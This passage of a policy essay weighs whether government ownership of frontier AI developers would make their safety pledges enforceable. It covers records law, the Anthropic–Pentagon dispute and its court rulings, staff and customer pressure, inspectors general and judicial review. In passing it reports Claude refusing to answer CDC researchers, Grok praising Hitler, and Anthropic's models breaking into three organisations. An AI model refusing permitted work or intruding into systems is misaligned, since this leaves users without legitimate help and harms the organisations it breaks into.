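The agency would fight hardest over the emails. One of the Act's exemptions protects advice that officials give before a decision, so that they can speak frankly. In *Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court applied it to draft reports on whether a rule for power plants' cooling systems would harm endangered species. Agencies must usually still release the facts in such documents, and since 2016 they have had to show that disclosing the rest would cause foreseeable harm. A staff member's warning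 that releasing the model was reckless might stay secret, but the agency should probably have to disclose a sentence stating that no outsider had tested it.

A classified programme would have more grounds for refusing records requests. The Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified information and information that another statute protects. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of university researchers who had worked on its mind-control experiments, because a statute protected its intelligence sources. An intelligence agency could try to withhold the names of AI testers on the same grounds.

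Agencies can sometimes refuse even to say whether records exist. Courts accepted this reply in the 1970s, after a journalist asked about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA had used to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. The reply is weaker once officials have discussed a subject openly. In 2013 an appeals court rejected the CIA's use of it for records about drone strikes because of officials' public statements.

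In the test case, having boasted about outside testing, the laboratory would therefore find it harder to deny knowledge of the subject. But it could admit that it held some records on the model's testing and refuse to say how many or describe them. An appeals court accepted that approach in 2004, when a law professor asked the CIA for its files on him. The reporter would then be unable to tell that the outside test report was not among the records. A judge could read the documents in private, but judges usually defer to officials on what would harm national security.

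### Reports that nobody would have to write

After a federal takeover, people would have to request records to learn some of what developers now publish without being asked. Developers release system cards with new models, describing the tests they ran and the dangers they found. A federal agency would not have to release these cards, publish the similar summaries that SB 53 requires, or report serious incidents to California.

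If the government bought all of Anthropic, the company would no longer have to file regular reports for investors or write a prospectus as frank as its 2026 one. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports under its own policy, which the new owner could cancel. A minority stake or a golden share would leave all these duties in place, although a president with a veto might discourage the company from doing more than the law required.

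Federal agencies must document their important decisions. Private citizens can do little to enforce this duty, because the Supreme Court held in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee* (1980) that they cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to recover records that an official has improperly removed. A laboratory that kept sparse records of its safety decisions would leave the public little to request.

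## Customers, staff and the company's power to refuse

Customers and employees can punish a broken safety pledge by leaving, without a lawsuit or a records request. A developer can likewise turn down a customer that wants it to drop a pledge. Anthropic did this to the US military in early 2026, and the dispute is the clearest evidence so far of what a private developer can refuse and the consequences of refusing.

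### What a bad reputation costs

A developer that breaks a pledge may lose customers and recruits, pay more for insurance and see its share price fall. These losses can be much larger than fines. In a 2008 study of 585 American companies that regulators had accused of misstating their finances, the economists Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin estimated that lost reputation cost the companies more than seven times as much as the legal penalties.

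Companies that harm strangers seem to suffer less for it. In 2005 Karpoff and two colleagues found that companies that had broken environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, with no sign of a separate loss of reputation. This is probably because customers and investors react when a company cheats them, whereas pollution mostly hurts other people. Many safety pledges also protect strangers, since the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer. Most customers might therefore stay in the test case.

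Customers and investors have often overlooked AI companies' safety failures. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in public posts, and within a week the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Anthropic raised $81 billion from investors in November 2026, less than four months after admitting that its models had broken into three organisations. Either company might have done better still with a cleaner record.

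Insurers could put steadier pressure on developers by charging careless ones more, but so far they have mostly tried to avoid the risk. In late 2025 several American insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies, which would not reward careful developers if the exclusions applied to everyone.

### What the Pentagon asked for

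US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military always banned two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military used the model, so the limits depended entirely on the contract.

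In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded a new term that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also thought existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with Americans' data.

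On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk (which lets the military exclude a supplier) or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

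Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon formalized the designation on 3 March under two statutes. The next morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the case for it, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

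### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations on 9 March, in a California trial court under one statute and in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, under the other. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand.

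The statute before Judge Lin, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system. She found that nothing in the record gave officials a reason to think Anthropic would do that. But her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers a risk from "any person". The majority held that the supplier did not need to intend harm. It also found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought that this statute, too, required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope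 Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The majority accepted that the Pentagon reasonably feared Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers at another agency. According to Judge Lin's ruling, that agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The Pentagon's wider worry does not depend on that episode, though, because a commander cannot renegotiate a contract in the middle of a battle, however good the supplier's motives are. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank sympathetic to Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Judge Lin had underrated the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

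Both rulings stand. The California court has permanently blocked the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252. The designation under the 2018 Act remains in force, so the Pentagon can still make contractors remove Claude from the work it covers (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone involved.

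On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided yet whether to do so.

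### What refusing cost Anthropic

More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's measures. One partner switched to a rival's model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Anthropic told Judge Lin that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and cut its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. She issued an injunction within a month, so nobody found out whether those forecasts were right. In its October prospectus, Anthropic still warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decided (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

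Some consumers rewarded Anthropic after OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the night of 27 February. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled the next day, while downloads of Claude rose by about half. Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. OpenAI soon amended its deal to rule out deliberate surveillance of Americans, and Sam Altman admitted that the original had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

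These figures show that customers can move quickly when a dispute is simple and well known. They cover only one day, though, and ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so they do not show that OpenAI lost much business. Anthropic had dropped its pause promise only four days before Claude topped the chart, and new users either did not know or did not mind. Customers are therefore likely to defend a pledge only when someone presents it as a story they can follow.

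On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He said that it refused to allow battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two uses in the court record. That morning the shares briefly fell to within 50 cents of their offer price, from a first-day high of $115.10, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But they had already closed well below that high before Michael spoke, and newly listed shares often swing, so it is unclear how much of the fall he caused.

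### Who could refuse after a takeover

Anthropic kept its two bans because it could decline the contract and then ask a judge to stop the punishment. The D.C. Circuit has made refusal more expensive, but it has not ruled that the government can force a developer to remove its limits. Whether the Defense Production Act allows that is unsettled, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it.

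A federal agency that ran the developer would have no such choice. If the president ordered it to allow the two uses, its head could object in private or resign, but the president could appoint someone more willing. The agency probably could not sue, because the Justice Department handles most agencies' lawsuits and courts generally will not hear disputes between officials who answer to the same president. It also could not use the First Amendment argument that won in California, because the amendment protects people from the government, not one part of the government from another.

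A government corporation might have slightly more power to refuse. The Tennessee Valley Authority has its own lawyers, and in 2002 an appeals court let it challenge an air-pollution order from the Environmental Protection Agency. But the president can dismiss the TVA's directors, and in 2025 Trump removed enough of them to leave the board unable to act on major business. If a government corporation sued over a president's order, he would probably replace its directors before the court ruled.

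Private ownership would not guarantee a refusal either. A conservator appointed by the president would decide whether the developer went to court, and would be unlikely to sue the president. If the government held only a minority stake, the managers could still sue, but they would be suing one of the company's largest shareholders.

#### Customers of a government developer

Customers would have less influence over a federal laboratory, because Congress would fund it even if nobody bought its products. Insurance would matter less too, because the government usually bears its own risks instead of buying coverage. A central Treasury fund also pays most court awards against the government, so losing a lawsuit may not reduce an agency's own budget.

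A government corporation that depends on sales revenue is more exposed to pressure from customers. The TVA's largest customer, the city utility in Memphis, spent several years considering whether to buy its electricity elsewhere, and eventually stayed. A government AI corporation would face similar pressure as long as customers had a good alternative. If the government merged the leading developers into one, customers might have to choose between that company's models and much weaker ones.

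Foreign customers might leave because of the takeover itself. In 2014 the German government ended a contract with the American telecoms company Verizon after revelations about US surveillance. A European hospital could similarly worry about giving patient records to a chatbot that the US government owned, even if the laboratory had kept every pledge.

### What staff can do

Researchers are harder to replace than customers. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a leading developer, describes a scenario in which the government forces a company to remove its model's safety behaviour. A few senior researchers leave, others stop working late, and the government is left with a company that has fallen behind. This is a thought experiment, not evidence, but parts of it rest on facts. A small number of people hold much of the knowledge, many of them are already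 rich, and California does not enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor.

Staff have changed companies' policies before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise less than seven years later, in February 2025.

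Resignations in 2026 had less visible effect. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Anthropic dropped its pause promise 15 days later. In March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the company's Pentagon deal, saying that surveillance and autonomous weapons had deserved more deliberation. OpenAI had already amended the deal and did not withdraw from it.

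Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor, in the D.C. Circuit, as the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows. They signed in a personal capacity while their employers were selling AI to the government.

Staff pressure does not always favour caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The board had a legal duty to OpenAI's charitable mission, while many of the employees were about to sell shares at a price that depended on the company's success.

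#### Working for the government

If the developer became a federal agency, its staff could still resign, and they might have more reason to. Most federal salaries cannot exceed about $200,000 a year, while Meta has offered some AI researchers tens of millions of dollars. Congress can make exceptions, as it has for the Tennessee Valley Authority, which has paid its chief executive about $10 million a year. But in 2015, while Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were in conservatorship, Congress capped their chief executives' pay at $600,000.

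Low pay would make it harder to replace staff who left, but that would not necessarily protect the pledge. Those who left might be the researchers who cared most about safety, who would also be the most likely to report a broken promise.

U.S. federal employees cannot legally strike. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who refused to return to work. Private-sector employees have a right to strike over their pay and working conditions, though perhaps not over a company's decision to release an untested model.

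Open letters are also riskier for federal staff because they have weaker free-speech rights. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency put about 140 employees on leave after they signed a letter accusing the agency's leaders of undermining its work.

Staff would have the least influence in a secret military programme. In July 1945, 70 scientists on the Manhattan Project signed a petition urging President Harry Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without first offering public terms of surrender. The Army classified the petition, and Truman appears never to have seen it before the bombs fell. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left the project in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb. Security officials suspected him of spying and told him not to explain his reasons to colleagues, and the project carried on without him. Members of the armed forces could not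 leave when they chose.

The table gives the likely effect of each form of control on these pressures.

| Form of control | Customers | Staff | Refusing the president in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders or contracts | Survives | Survives | Survives, unless a binding order removes the choice |
| Minority stake or golden share | Survives | Survives | Survives in law, but managers may hesitate |
| Conservatorship | Survives | Weakens if Congress limits pay | Lapses in practice |
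| Government corporation | Weakens | Weakens | Mostly lapses |
| Agency or military programme | Mostly lapses | Weakens, and nearly lapses in secret work | Lapses |

### Would a government developer wait longer?

Supporters of public ownership can reply that commercial pressure also leads developers to break pledges. Competition was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pause promise. A private developer that stops to run more tests loses sales to its rivals and still has to pay for the computing power it has ordered. A government laboratory funded by taxes could afford to pause for the tests.

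Aviation gives this argument some support. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA grounded its shuttles for 32 months but kept its funding. When regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months, the company lost about $20 billion.

But *Challenger* also shows that an organisation can hurry without a profit motive. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against flying in the cold. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers withdrew the advice. NASA was under pressure to keep to the ambitious flight schedule it had promised, and its contractor gave in to an important customer.

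The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 is a useful test of the opposite claim, that a company seeking profit will not wait. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic would put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how closely the model follows human values and intentions). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

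Mathur reports Amodei's argument that a six-week delay is substantial, because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. On those figures, Anthropic was giving up between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over China. It accepted the delay 11 days after listing its shares, so the profit motive did not rule out a costly delay. It probably helped that the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not outside investors, control the board.

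Anthropic's delay is also limited. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, and that Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress on security was not good enough by January. Anthropic alone will judge whether that progress is good enough.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become, but OpenAI did not announce a delay of its own that day. A developer that waits alone therefore still risks falling behind. Amodei wants Congress to pass a law that would block all developers from training or releasing models that reach certain capabilities before safety and security have caught up. Each developer would lose less by delaying because its competitors would have to wait too, and the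 government would not need to own any of the companies.

Neither that law nor public ownership would remove the rivalry between states. Amodei still opposes a complete halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A government would probably feel that fear more strongly than a company does. In the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon pressed for fewer limits, while Anthropic, which needed to make money, gave up a contract worth up to $200 million to keep them. A president who valued the lead over China would have little reason to give up much of it for testing, even if the laboratory did not need to make money.

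## Checks that apply only to public bodies, and their record

Supporters of nationalisation argue that a government developer would answer to the public in ways a company does not. Voters choose the president and Congress, but not who runs Anthropic or OpenAI. Charles Jennings, who once ran an AI company, argued in *Politico Magazine* in 2023 that the United States should nationalise advanced AI, as it did atomic energy after the Second World War. A federal laboratory would have to justify its budget to Congress, and government auditors could search its files. People it harmed could ask a judge to overturn its decisions, and anyone could request its records under the Freedom of Information Act.

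Adam Thierer, a technology-policy researcher, opposes every form of government control of AI companies, from outright ownership to small stakes. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that officials would end up deciding which companies deserve support and which technical approaches to develop. He would rather tax or regulate AI companies like any others. His main worry is innovation, but the argument also bears on pledges, because officials who had picked a developer would share the blame for its failures and so have a reason to keep them quiet.

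In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026), Mike Masnick suggests that companies would give the government the proposed stakes to stop the president from attacking them. If he is right, a government stake would protect a developer from scrutiny.

### Congress

Congress can already question private developers, as Senator Grassley did when he asked Meta about the two employees it had allegedly fired. A takeover would also give Congress control over the developer's budget. Congress could then refuse to fund a project, or forbid the developer to spend anything on releasing a model that no outsider had tested.

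In 2003 Congress cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal data. Newspapers had drawn attention to the programme less than a year earlier. But a classified part of the law that cut the funding allowed some of the work to continue, and in 2006 a reporter found that several projects had moved to a research office linked to the National Security Agency.

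Congress has to write its conditions into the law, because an agency's statements to a committee do not bind the agency. For several years the Indian Health Service told Congress that it was running a programme for disabled Native American children in the Southwest. In 1985 it closed the programme and reassigned the staff. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) the Supreme Court unanimously held that judges could not review the decision, because Congress had given the agency a lump sum and no law required it to spend any of the money on those children. A laboratory funded on the same terms could stop paying outside testers, even if it had told Congress every year that it paid them.

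Congress also has trouble making a president spend money. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the Trump administration withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid that Congress had approved, while a lawsuit over the money continued. If Congress set aside money for outside testing, a president who disliked the testers' findings could try to withhold it.

Hearings depend on which party runs the committees and on whether witnesses turn up. House Democrats subpoenaed Don McGahn, President Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office. The State Department took over work from USAID, the foreign-aid agency, in July 2025. Democrats have promised to investigate USAID's closure when they take control of Congress in January 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Six Senior State Department Officials Leave* (2026). In the test case,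 a committee run by the president's own party might never ask about the missing test, and by the time the other party could ask, the model might have been in use for a year or more.

### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress and publishes most of its findings. In 2018 it reported that Pentagon testers had found serious cyber weaknesses in nearly all the weapons under development they tested between 2012 and 2017. Two testers broke into one system within an hour and took full control within a day. Officials in charge of the weapons told GAO they thought their systems were secure, and some dismissed the test results as unrealistic.

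GAO could examine an AI laboratory in the same way. In the test case, its auditors could ask for the outside testers' report and tell Congress that none existed. Unlike a plaintiff in court, they would not need to show that the untested model had hurt anyone.

GAO is also harder for a president to control than the FTC. The president appoints its head, the comptroller general, for a 15-year term, but only Congress can remove them. Congress's removal power also limits what GAO can do, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. GAO can therefore publish its findings but cannot order an agency to act on them. In 2014 it concluded that the Pentagon had broken the law by exchanging five Guantánamo Bay detainees for Bowe Bergdahl, a captured American soldier, without giving Congress 30 days' notice, but nobody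 was penalized.

GAO has continued to criticise the government since 2025. In September 2026 it found that the State Department had incomplete or inaccurate information about the foreign-aid awards it had taken over, as IBTimes UK reported. GAO would have less access to a secret laboratory, because it cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence.

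### Inspectors general

An inspector general investigates an agency from the inside. Congress created most of these offices under a 1978 law, and federal statutes now provide for 74 of them, according to Third Way's *Fraud Watchdogs*. Inspectors general can read their agency's records and subpoena documents from outsiders. They report to the agency's head and to Congress, but like GAO they cannot order the agency to make changes.

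In the test case, an inspector general would be best placed to find the truth at a classified laboratory, because the office's staff would already have security clearances. The main exception is the Pentagon, where the defence secretary can stop an inquiry to protect national security and must then tell Congress. A new government corporation might have no inspector general unless Congress gave it one, as it has for the Tennessee Valley Authority.

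#### The dismissals of 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, President Trump fired 17 inspectors general. Each received a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for each dismissal, and Trump gave neither. Ronald Reagan also dismissed the inspectors general when he took office in 1981, before Congress passed the notice rule, though he later rehired some of them.

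Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them because the president could give notice and fire them again 30 days later (Government Executive, *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides*, 2025). She put off deciding whether the government owed them back pay until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, the case on firing FTC commissioners. In July 2026, after that ruling, she told both sides to prepare to argue for judgment without a trial. Even if the inspectors general win, other people will have run their offices since early 2025.

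Inspectors general now issue fewer reports. Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) compares the inspectors general of the Cabinet departments in the six months to March 2026 with their average from 2020 to 2024. On average, they issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports. Their staffs had shrunk by 19% since December 2024. The offices for Treasury, Education and Housing had the deepest staff cuts, and their investigative reports fell the most, each by more than half. A 43-day government shutdown during those six months may explain some of the decline, but the staff cuts will last longer than the shutdown did.

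The replacement inspectors general include a former Republican congressman and a co-author of Project 2025, the conservative plan for Trump's second term, according to Broadwater (2026) in *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission*. He reports that the new appointees have concentrated on alleged fraud in the states instead of investigating their own agencies. An inspector general with the same priorities at an AI laboratory might never look for the missing test.

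Agency heads can also weaken an inspector general without firing anyone. The inspector general's office at the Federal Housing Finance Agency, the conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, was involved in an investigation of the agency's director, Bill Pulte. In autumn 2026 Pulte moved to cut the office's budget by more than 60%, according to Talking Points Memo's *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him*. The office's staff told Congress that they would have to stop nearly all criminal investigations. A conservator running an AI developer could cut its own inspector general's budget in the same way.

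An inspector general's office can still publish an embarrassing finding about its own secretary. In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general's office reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken department rules by sending details of an imminent strike in Yemen over Signal, a commercial messaging app. The finding had little effect. Hegseth called the report a total exoneration and kept his job.

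### Asking a judge to enforce the pledge

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets people harmed by a federal agency's decision ask a judge to overturn it. They have to show that the decision was unlawful or that the agency had no reasonable basis for it. The judge can cancel the decision but cannot award damages. The Act covers most government corporations but not private companies, even those in which the government owns shares. The public could therefore use it against the developer only after a takeover had made the developer an agency or a government corporation that the Act covers.

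Many people who worry about an untested model could not sue over it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a surveillance law because they feared that the government was listening to their calls with foreign contacts. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not sue because they had not shown that the government was about to intercept those calls. For the same reason, a court would probably dismiss a suit by someone who merely feared what an untested model might do. A company that criminals had attacked with the model's help would be in a better position to sue.

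A judge would probably not review the laboratory's false statement either, because the Act covers only final decisions with legal consequences. Tobacco companies sued the Environmental Protection Agency over a report that classified second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2002 because the report did not require anyone to do anything. A press release that falsely claimed outside testing would be even harder to challenge. The model's release would be easier to challenge, although the laboratory could argue that offering people a chatbot does not change anyone's legal rights.

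#### Why a promise is not enough

Even if a plaintiff clears those obstacles, the Supreme Court's decision in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) makes it very difficult to get a judge to order the laboratory to carry out the promised test. In that case, environmentalists complained that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage wild land in Utah, and pointed out that the agency's plan for one area had promised to monitor the vehicles there.

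The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Judges can order an agency to take an action only if it is discrete and the law requires it. The general duty to protect the land was too broad for a judge to supervise, and the promise to monitor vehicles described what the agency hoped to do if it had the money. Outside testing before each release is discrete enough to meet the first condition, but if the laboratory had promised it only on its website, no law would require it.

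An agency must follow its own binding rules. Joseph Accardi faced deportation in the early 1950s and asked the Board of Immigration Appeals to let him stay. Justice Department regulations required the Board to use its own judgement. Accardi alleged that it had not, because the attorney general had already circulated a list of "unsavory characters" that included his name. In *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954) the Supreme Court held that the attorney general could not dictate the Board's decision while the regulations remained in force. Accardi lost the next year, after a judge found that the Board's members had made up their own minds.

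Courts still apply this principle, even to intelligence agencies. In July 2026 an appeals court ruled two to one that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had to follow their own dismissal procedures before firing 19 officers who had worked on diversity programmes. The ruling let the officers appeal inside the agencies and ask for other jobs while the case continued. Blaze News' *No slaughter for the CIA's DEI office* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge, who argued that Congress had given intelligence chiefs "unfettered discretion" over firing.

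The *Accardi* principle does not help everyone equally. The intelligence officers were enforcing rules that protected them personally, but in *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball* (1970) the Supreme Court let an agency relax rules it had written mainly to keep its own work orderly. A laboratory could argue that its testing rule was of this second type.

Policy statements and staff manuals are usually not legally binding. In 1974 Ann Hansen asked a Social Security official whether she qualified for benefits. He wrongly said no and, contrary to the agency's manual, did not advise her to apply in writing. She lost about a year of benefits. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981) the Supreme Court ruled against her, partly because the manual had no legal force. A laboratory's testing handbook would probably have no more legal force than that manual.

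#### Relying on what officials say

Private parties who rely on a promise can sometimes use estoppel, a rule that stops someone from going back on their word, but it rarely works against the federal government. For example, Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder, received a disability pension that he would lose if he earned too much. He asked Navy staff how much he could earn from driving a school bus, and they gave him an out-of-date answer. The government then stopped his pension for six months, which cost him $3,993.

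In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against Richmond because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only when Congress has authorised them. If officials could create a right to money by giving bad advice, they could spend money that Congress had never approved. The Court noted that it had overturned every estoppel ruling against the government that it had reviewed. In the test case, a hospital that bought the laboratory's model because of the testing promise therefore could not use estoppel to get compensation.

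### What would make the pledge binding

A laboratory could make its pledge enforceable by turning it into a regulation. The text would need mandatory language, such as "the laboratory must not release a model until an outside evaluator has tested it", and the laboratory would normally have to publish a draft and consider the public's comments. It could repeal the regulation later, but only by going through the same process and giving good reasons.

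Courts enforce that duty to give reasons. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court held that the government had not justified the change, because it had not considered requiring airbags alone. California's SB 53 requires less of a private developer, which can change its framework first and explain the change afterwards.

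The comment process does not apply to military functions, so a Pentagon laboratory could adopt or repeal its testing rule without asking for public comment. A presidential order would not help outsiders much either, because most executive orders end with a clause that bars anyone from enforcing them in court.

An act of Congress would be stronger than a regulation, because neither the laboratory nor the president could repeal it alone. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress barred the Department of Homeland Security from substantially reducing the functions of FEMA, its disaster agency. In 2025 the department's leaders told FEMA to plan to cut half its staff. A judge ruled in September 2026 that the plan was unlawful, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts was unlawful* (2026). If the department had only promised to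 leave FEMA alone, the unions that sued would have had much less to rely on. But the judge did not immediately order a remedy, and the department had already abandoned the plan.

*Trump v. Slaughter* does not appear to threaten such a law, because the Supreme Court has never questioned the general procedures that Congress sets for agencies' work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A statute requiring outside testing before release would set such a procedure. The president could still fire an official who insisted on following it.

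### Do public bodies obey safety rules?

The best evidence on whether public ownership leads to safer conduct comes from pollution and drinking water. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2015) compared public and private facilities that do the same work under the same federal rules. They studied 3,102 power plants (about 11% public) and 1,009 hospitals (about 18% public) under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 large water utilities (about 89% public) under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

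The table gives the gap between public facilities and similar private ones after the researchers adjusted for other differences, including size, past violations, state, and local poverty and unemployment.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Air: any violation during the year | About 9% more likely |
| Air: a serious or persistent violation | About 20% more likely |
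| Air: a fine after a violation | About 20% less likely |
| Water: violations of health standards | 14% more |
| Water: missed tests or late reports | 29% more |
| Water: formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less likely, which could be chance |

The percentages make the gap look larger than it is. About one facility in 20 had a serious air violation in a given year, so a 20% increase adds about one more violator per 100 facilities. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, the gap became too small to distinguish from chance. The water results matter more for the test case, because the widest gap was in monitoring. Public utilities were more likely to skip the tests, run them badly or report them late.

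Konisky and Teodoro think public managers find it harder to raise money for compliance, since voters dislike higher water bills. Regulators also have less reason to punish a public body, because taxpayers pay the fine and nobody can close the only water supplier in town. Sometimes the law does not allow a fine. States could not fine federal sites over hazardous waste until Congress passed the Federal Facility Compliance Act in 1992.

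A public body that loses in court can also ask politicians to change the law. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the TVA from finishing the Tellico Dam in Tennessee because the dam would have wiped out the snail darter, a small endangered fish. The next year Congress exempted the dam, and the TVA completed it.

#### What other studies found

Findings from other research on water systems are mixed. A 2008 study by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that public and private systems differed little in how well they followed the rules, though Konisky and Teodoro argue that its detailed results are broadly consistent with their own. In 2018 Maura Allaire and two colleagues examined health violations at 17,900 systems over a much longer period, 1982 to 2015, and found that private systems were more likely to comply.

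Studies of care homes point the other way. A 2009 review covered 82 studies comparing commercial nursing homes with a non-profit group that included some public homes. In 40 of the studies, every clear difference in the quality of care favoured the non-profit group, and in three, every clear difference favoured the commercial homes.

The economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny suggested in 1997 why the better owner might depend on the service. A private owner keeps whatever it saves by cutting costs, so it is tempted to cut the parts of quality that can't be checked by customers or through contracts. An inspector can measure the arsenic in tap water but will struggle to measure kindness to a patient with dementia. The thoroughness of an AI safety test is closer to kindness in this respect, which weakens the case for relying on private developers.

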